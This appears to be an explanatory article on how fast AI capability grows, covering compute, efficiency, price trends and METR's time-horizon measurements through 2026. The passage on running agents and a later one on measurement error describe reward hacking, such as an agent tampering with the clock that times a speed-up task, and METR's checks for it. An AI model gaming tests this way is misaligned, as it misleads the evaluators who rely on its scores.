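| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls to about a thirteenth each year | 3.3 months |
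| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Grows 2.5 times a year | 9 months |

Compute, efficiency and price figures don't measure the best model's ability. A developer can double its spending on compute and get a model that is only slightly better, and prices can halve over a few months in which no model beats the previous best results.

### What Nadella said was doubling

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used the six-month figure in a series of speeches, usually alongside Moore's law, but what he said was doubling kept changing. At *Microsoft Build 2024*, on May 21, he attributed AI's progress to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and said "these things" were "scaling every six months or doubling every six months". In his *Berlin Germany AI Tour Keynote* in October 2024, he said "performance" was doubling and proposed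 "tokens or performance per dollar per watt" as a new currency for countries.

The best-known version comes from Nadella's *Ignite Keynote* (2024) on November 19. He said that Moore's law had doubled performance every 18 months and that, with AI, "we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so". He did not define performance. He called scaling laws empirical observations, not physical laws, and said some scepticism about them was healthy. In the headline of its *Microsoft Ignite* report, Computer Weekly left out this caution and wrote that AI "capabilities", rather than performance, double every six months.

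In January 2025, Nadella spoke of a doubling of "capacity" in the *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*. When Microsoft next reported its earnings, he spoke of performance again, and according to Windows Central he credited pre-training, inference (running a trained model) and system design.

Nadella gave no source for the figure at Build or at Ignite, but it may well have come from an Epoch AI chart. *Microsoft Build 2024 Updates* (Sato, 2024), a slide deck recapping the Build conference, starts with this chart under the heading "Scaling laws". The chart shows the compute used to train notable AI models growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, which is a doubling every 5.9 months. The deck doesn't prove that Nadella used this trend, but if he did, his figure described the compute developers put into their models.

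### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI counts training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations, which is close to the 3.1 × 10²³ listed in Epoch AI's database.

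Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the compute used by 428 notable models published since 2010. It reports growth of 4.4 times a year in one place and 4.7 times (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2) in another. Either way, compute doubled every five to six months. The models are scattered widely around the line, and publication date explains only 60% of the variation. For example, xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used about 270 times as much compute as LG's EXAONE Deep 32B, released a month later.

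The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), covers only frontier language models since 2020. Their training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6). "Every six months or so" is therefore a fair description of how fast training compute doubles.

Most of that growth comes from developers spending more. The cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute, although the periods don't match exactly.

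More compute has generally produced better models, and Epoch AI considers it the main driver of progress. But the relationship is too loose for compute to be a good measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of GPT-4o's compute, yet it scores about four points higher on the ECI than the last GPT-4o snapshot (the intervals overlap). Progress on the ECI also sped up sharply when reasoning models arrived, whereas Epoch AI fits one steady growth rate to training compute from 2020 onwards.

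### Why twice the compute is not twice the capability

The scaling laws that Nadella invoked explain part of this. During pre-training, a language model tries to predict the next token, and its error is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As compute (C) increases, this error (L) falls along a regular curve, which in its simplest form is:

L = k · C^(−α)

Here k is a constant and α sets how quickly the error falls. If α = 0.05, a value picked for illustration, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the error falls by 3.4%. Each further doubling cuts the remaining error by another 3.4%.

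| Compute, compared with the starting model | Error, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 96.6% |
| 10 times | 89.1% |
| 100 times | 79.4% |
| 1,000 times | 70.8% |
| 1 million times | 50.1% |

Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. If compute grows 5 times a year, that would take more than eight years. With α = 0.1, each doubling of compute would cut the error by 6.7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times the compute. More realistic versions of the formula also include a floor that the error can't fall below, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

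Prediction error measures how well a model guesses text, and a small improvement in it can make a large difference to what the model gets done, so the 3.4% per doubling can't be read as growth in capability. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. On other jobs, the same improvement would change almost nothing. The scaling law doesn't account for which kind of job a user has, so a doubling of compute can't be converted into a doubling of usefulness or any other fixed gain.

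### Mollick's "5 to 14 months"

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, wrote in April 2024 that the best current estimates "show capabilities doubling ever [sic] 5 to 14 months." The claim appears in *What just happened, what is happening next*, a post in his newsletter *One Useful Thing*.

Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the study Mollick cited "says literally nothing about capabilities improving". The study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Marcus was right about the study, but he was wrong to take the small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as a sign that progress was running out, since the first reasoning models came out five months later.

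The figures match those in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text used to test how well a model predicts words. They fitted scaling laws to these results, with an added allowance for better methods. If a newer model predicts the text as well as an older one with a quarter of the training compute, the methods have become four times as efficient. At the estimated rate, that takes 16 months.

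Mollick's statement differs from the finding in two ways. First, halving the compute needed for a result means the same result can be reached with half as much compute, which doesn't make the result twice as good. Second, "5 to 14 months" is the uncertainty range Ho and colleagues gave for a single average rate. If the halving time is 5 months, efficiency grows 5.3-fold a year, and if it is 14 months, efficiency grows 1.8-fold.

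Better methods help developers build better models, because a lab with a fixed budget can train as if it had more compute. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, the effect is the same as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, this increases "effective" compute about 14-fold a year. In the example above, with α = 0.05, that would lower prediction error by about 12% a year. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods did between 2012 and 2023.

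Later work casts doubt on whether there is a single efficiency trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute individual innovations save at different scales. For very small models, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Halving the compute needed every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 would cut it by a factor of around 90,000. The gap is very large, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same innovations.

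This is because some innovations save more when a developer uses more compute. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Efficiency therefore seems to have improved in a few large jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them, so an average halving time is a weak guide to the next eight months.

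Mollick has since used a more defensible measure. In *The twilight of the chatbots*, a post from June 2026, "steady doubling of capability" refers to the hours of work an AI system can do from a single prompt, which at least measures what AI gets done.

### Capability per parameter

Developers can also use better methods to make models smaller. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its capability per parameter (weight). Because no one can measure capability in absolute terms, the paper measures density relative to a set of reference models. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well on benchmarks as a reference model would with 6 billion, its density is 2.

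A group from Tsinghua University then plotted the highest density reached at each date. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the result as a doubling about every 3.3 months across 29 widely used open base models. At that rate, a score that needs a 12-billion-parameter model today would need a model with about 1 billion parameters in a year.

This matters a great deal for phones and laptops, which have little memory. The largest models may not improve at the same pace, because a small model can catch up with last year's best even if this year's best is no better. The doubling also depends on the choice of reference models and benchmarks. If developers tune small models to do well on those benchmarks, measured density will rise faster than usefulness.

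The density trend does not hold for at least one important ability, factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested this ability in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models ten times larger scored about 15 percentage points higher, so a doubling in size corresponded to about 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months for factual recall, as it does on reasoning benchmarks, a model of fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. The actual gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

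The proposed explanation is that facts take up parameters and can't be compressed much further, whereas newer models use the rest of their parameters more efficiently. A small model that reads receipts on a phone might get better at adding them up from one year to the next without storing any more facts about the shops that issued them.

Lists of capability growth still include figures like these. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) group training compute, shrinking model size and METR's seven-month doubling of task length as exponentially growing capabilities. They conclude that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and could be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Only the METR figure supports this arithmetic, and only for task length. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen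 whether the trend applies to real-world work.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Of these quantities, price probably matters most to people who use AI. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, of what it was. *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026, which summarises their report, calls this the fastest decline of any transformative technology they compared, four times faster than DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries.

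In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI set milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price of reaching each one. The price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the milestones, the decline ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, and the fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last. A single rate, such as a factor of 13 a year, averages over very different rates of decline.

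Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. If chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, they account for a price drop of about a third, and the remaining eight- or ninefold drop must come from elsewhere. Smaller models, more efficient serving software and lower profit margins could all contribute. For example, Nadella said at Build in 2024 that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper and 6 times faster since its launch 14 months earlier.

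Suppose a company receives a million invoices a year, and a model that is good enough to check them costs 10 cents per invoice, or $100,000 for all of them. If the price falls by 47% a quarter, the same work costs about $7,900 a year later. The model makes the same mistakes, but the company can now afford to check every invoice instead of a sample. It could also run each check several times and send the disagreements to a person, which would catch some of the mistakes. A price cut can therefore make a deployed system better even if the best model hasn't changed.

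The company only gets the full saving if it holds its standards fixed and keeps switching to the cheapest model that meets them. Prices fall more slowly for buyers who stay in the same part of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) analysed token prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Someone who always buys the current mid-tier model pays a slowly falling price for a model that keeps improving, so they get part of the gain as better quality instead of a lower price.

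A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a smaller bill, because reasoning models use many more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the hardest tasks a new model can solve are often expensive at first, but argues that the expense is temporary because the price of any given capability drops so quickly afterwards. Even so, a company that always gives the newest model its hardest problems can keep paying the high early price for years, while the problems it used to find hard become cheap to solve.

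### The supply of chips

Growth in the total supply of AI chips has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 9 months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

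Total capacity in use is a different measure from quarterly sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the doubling time of global AI computing capacity at 7 months. A November headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6 times in a year, or a doubling about every 8.7 months. Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because it depends on more than the number of calculations a chip can do. That is a doubling about every 5.5 months, close to the popular six-month figure, but it measures how much agent work the world's chips can run at once, which could double without any agent becoming more capable.

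Chip supply helps show whether training compute can keep growing at its current rate. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year while total capacity grows 2.6 times, those runs' share of the world's AI compute nearly doubles each year, unless developers also train for longer. Epoch AI expects the current trends to last through 2030. But a share can't keep doubling indefinitely, so eventually either chip supply has to grow faster or training compute has to grow more slowly.

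## How the task time horizon and its doubling time are measured

METR's time horizon measures work that AI systems finish, unlike figures for compute, chips and prices. METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks and bases each task's length on how long people take. It then estimates the task length at which each agent has a 50% chance of success, plots those lengths against the models' release dates, and fits a line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

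### Choosing tasks and timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. The other 66 were single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, which METR added to measure models from before 2023.

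| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

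Each METR task comes with complete instructions, and a program scores the result. If the task were to total the travel expenses in last month's receipts, someone would first have to supply photographs of all the receipts, write down what counts as travel, and work out the correct total.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

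METR keeps only the successful attempts and combines their times with a geometric mean. For n times, this is the nth root of their product:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits METR's later steps because they also use logarithms. It also limits the effect of one very slow person.

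Dropping the failures excludes almost half of people's attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (they succeeded in 286 of 558). If someone works for six hours and gives up, that time doesn't count toward the task's recorded length, so METR may underestimate how long hard tasks take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, though it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

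In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR instead says its task times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it hires know much less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

METR uses an expert's estimate of a task's length when it has no usable human times. It did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that version that take eight hours or more, so the lengths that matter most for the newest models are mainly estimates.

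### Running the agents

METR tests an agent, which is a model inside a harness. Before the main test, METR staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and fix problems that would make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The agent then attempts a separate, larger set of tasks, with six independent runs per task (Kwa and colleagues used eight), for about 1,000 runs in total. In each run, it works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

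METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

An agent can also pass a task by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that is supposed to speed up a program might tamper with the clock that times it. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to do the task.

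The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR doesn't test every release, so its list is not a complete record of frontier models. After its update of May 8, 2026, it still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### From success rates to a horizon

An agent usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. To summarise this relationship, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, using logistic regression:

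p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, the software finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or 50%.

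The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar curve, but it estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of people's times.

METR also reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks then counts as much as two unrelated tasks. Without this step, an agent that was especially good at the tasks in one large family would get too high a horizon.

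To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the point where the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. With natural logarithms, β must then be about 0.86, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes people | Predicted success rate |
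|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% |
| 50 hours | 12% |

This curve slopes gently, so an agent with a five-hour horizon fails some half-hour tasks and completes some that take people more than a week. For the same reason, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on any one task only modestly. If the agent's horizon rose from five hours to ten while β stayed the same, its success rate would rise from 36% to 50% on ten-hour tasks and from 80% to 88% on one-hour tasks.

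Many users would prefer to know the 99% horizon. Extending this curve to 99% would give a task length of about a minute and a half, but METR does not publish such figures. Measuring them properly would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

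### From horizons to a doubling time

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of the models that were at the frontier when they came out. With base-2 logarithms, the line is:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here d is the release date in days, a is the line's height on day zero, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. If b is 0.005, for instance, the horizon doubles every 200 days.

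METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of METR's statistical model. Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale does assume a constant growth rate. But when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

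To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. Each time, they drew task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The doubling time is more certain than any one model's horizon. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the trend line, which determines the doubling time, doesn't change much. Similarly, a ruler with wrongly sized inches could still show that a child had grown by 10%.

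### A worked example

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of January 2026, puts the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Their release dates, March 14, 2023 and November 24, 2025, are 986 days apart. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(320 / 3.5) = log₂(91.4) ≈ 6.5

Dividing 986 days by 6.5 doublings gives a doubling time of about 151 days, or five months. METR's own fit to the record-setting models since 2023 gives 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

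The two answers differ because progress was uneven. GPT-4's November 2023 snapshot had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March snapshot's, and GPT-4o reached about 5 minutes in May 2024. Nearly all the growth came in the 18 months after that. The table compares seven of METR's measurements with a least-squares line fitted to those seven points.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Horizon on the line |
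|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first snapshot) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (later snapshot) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 67 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 88 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 159 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 284 minutes |

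METR fits its line to more models, but a line fitted to these seven also gives a doubling time of about 131 days. The low results for the two models after GPT-4 pull the left end of this line below GPT-4's point, to 1.5 minutes. The line then rises to 284 minutes over 986 days. That is about 7.5 doublings, one more than between the measured horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 over the same period.

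If METR's measurements are right, the horizon of the best model took an average of 151 days to double over this period. The fitted figure of 131 days uses all the data, so it is less affected by errors in the first and last measurements, but it smooths over a slow start and a fast finish. A forecast that assumes the recent pace will continue would use a shorter doubling time than either.

Using only two models also makes the estimate very uncertain. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The most extreme combinations of these endpoints give doubling times of 112 and 213 days. That range is too wide, because it assumes that METR overestimated one model and underestimated the other, but the errors tend to go in the same direction.

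Even the point estimates can change after publication. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. This is probably why Lewis's essay on measuring capability gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 320. With 293 minutes and the GPT-4 figure unchanged, the doubling time in this example would be 154 days.

### The original result

The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues' paper, which first appeared in March 2025. Its current version covers 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was about 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings in just over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. "Every six months or so" is within that interval. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 204 days.

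The paper already contained a sign of faster growth, as o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But only seven frontier models had come out in 2024 and early 2025, so Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on that period alone.

The researchers also looked at why agents failed. In 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 snapshot from November 2023, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, which was the most common problem. Only two of 32 failed runs by o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, failed that way, and in half of them the agent gave up or stopped too early. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, it helps explain how horizons can grow so fast. There are many chances to make a mistake in a long task, so an agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else can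 get much further than one that repeats them.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, but the faster recent trend gave 2027 or even late 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have to double five times to reach 167 hours. A model would reach that horizon in September 2028 if each doubling took 207 days, or in September 2027 if each took 131 days. Both dates assume that the trend continues, and they apply to software tasks like METR's, not to a month of work in general.

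### The update of November 2026

By 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons harder to estimate. When an agent passes nearly every task, few tasks are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

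In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The problem was worse by June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, but they couldn't rule out a much stronger one.

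METR needed harder tasks, and on November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an updated evaluation of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the evaluation adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

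The doubling time quoted from the update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is not strong evidence that progress sped up during 2026, because 110 days is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days. METR had also changed the tasks. In January, a change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models.

News reports easily mix up these versions. The original plot showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America says it showed one every four months. The four-month figure matches the January 2026 fit to models released since 2023.

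Longer tasks should help METR distinguish between the strongest models, but they are harder to time. Each attempt at a month-long task would occupy a skilled person for a month, and METR would need several successful attempts to calculate a useful average. As tasks get longer, the horizon is likely to depend more on experts' estimates of how long people would take.

### What a time horizon does not mean

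A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that an AI system can work alone for five hours. METR doesn't use the agent's own working time in the calculation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent's horizon also wouldn't increase if it ran all night on a task that would take a person ten minutes.

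METR would count entering 1,000 receipts, at a minute each, as a one-minute task done 1,000 times, even though it would take a person almost 17 hours. An agent that can enter one receipt can enter them all, one at a time or in parallel. METR's long tasks are ones that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

METR's tasks don't represent most jobs, which involve other people and results that a program can't score. The horizon therefore doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a full day's work. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer or a new employee, not with someone who knows the project well.

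This last difference can be large. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held elsewhere, an experienced member of the team would take between 17 minutes and an hour to do a task at the limit of a five-hour horizon.

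By definition, an agent is predicted to fail half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. When METR announced the original result in *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, it said the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which group a particular two-hour task belongs to. Running the agent again may help if the task is in the mixed group, but probably won't if the agent always fails it.

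## How much the doubling time depends on tasks and statistics

METR calculates its doubling time from the slope of a line through models' time horizons, so the estimate can change even if the models don't. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and retested many of the same models, and its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth.

### The revision of January 2026

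METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. That left 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new set. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

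METR then remeasured 14 of the original 33 models. It left out the rest for several reasons, including that some were no longer available and others had been far behind the frontier when released.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
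| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to 6.4.

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new trend line uses their old horizons. The revision lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 snapshots, which are near the middle of the period, and raised those of the newest models. These changes nearly cancel out in the overall slope, but they make the trend curve upward, and a straight line fits slightly less well.

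GPT-4 is the first point in a trend that starts in 2023, so lowering it makes the line steeper. The estimated horizon of its March 2023 snapshot fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. If we use only these two models, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 151, and about four-fifths of the change comes from GPT-4. Re-estimating a model that was almost three years old therefore made recent progress look faster. METR's own fit uses more models, including GPT-5, whose estimated horizon rose by 55%.

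The switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect explains little of the change. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in Vivaria and 57 in Inspect, and o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. But that interval shows how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and the two versions have 155 tasks in common. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends. It considers the new set better, though it had no strict rule for which tasks to include.

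The start date affects the doubling time even more than the tasks do. With the revised tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The 2024 figure is the least certain of the three, because it uses the fewest models and begins when GPT-4o's horizon was well below the trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about ten times a year and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of developers' compute spending. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months still matches tenfold annual growth, so it shows no slowdown yet, but a trend line that includes earlier models would be slow to show one.

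In January 2026, Cotra had to choose between the trends to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because recent progress might have been faster, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

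Analysts can reach very different forecasts from the same data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to the revised results. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Weak evidence on long tasks

METR's revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks (16%), compared with six of the original 14 (43%). METR's intervals leave out error in task lengths, because the calculation treats every length as known exactly.

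The additional tasks were soon too easy for the best models. METR (2026) called the revised set nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page. This helps explain METR's warning in May about measurements above that length. If an agent goes from always failing one of those five tasks to always passing it, its success rate in that range rises by 20 percentage points.

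METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the measurement can't show whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough. METR had misapplied regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values, in its curve-fitting software. In a research note, METR (2026) reports that correcting this mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

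Strong models are more sensitive to this kind of mistake because they fail so few tasks that their 50% point depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. If the penalty makes the curve too flat, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. METR had first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Cotra's figure of about 12 hours came two days after the correction. If that was the corrected figure, the original could have been as high as 15 hours.

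Cheating also introduces error, since a pass obtained by cheating raises the agent's horizon if METR's reviewers miss it. Scoring can also be too harsh. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which an evaluation penalised agents for correctly following instructions to aim for a specified score.

METR's November 2026 task set eases the shortage of long tasks more than the shortage of measured human times. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR can therefore measure beyond the old limit of 16 hours. But Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Adding long tasks doesn't prevent cheating either, although each wrongly scored run counts for less when there are more tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the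 full title of their update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler estimated how much errors in the human times matter in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. Some tasks have only a few timed attempts, and others have none that succeeded. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation instead of treating each time as exact. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public.

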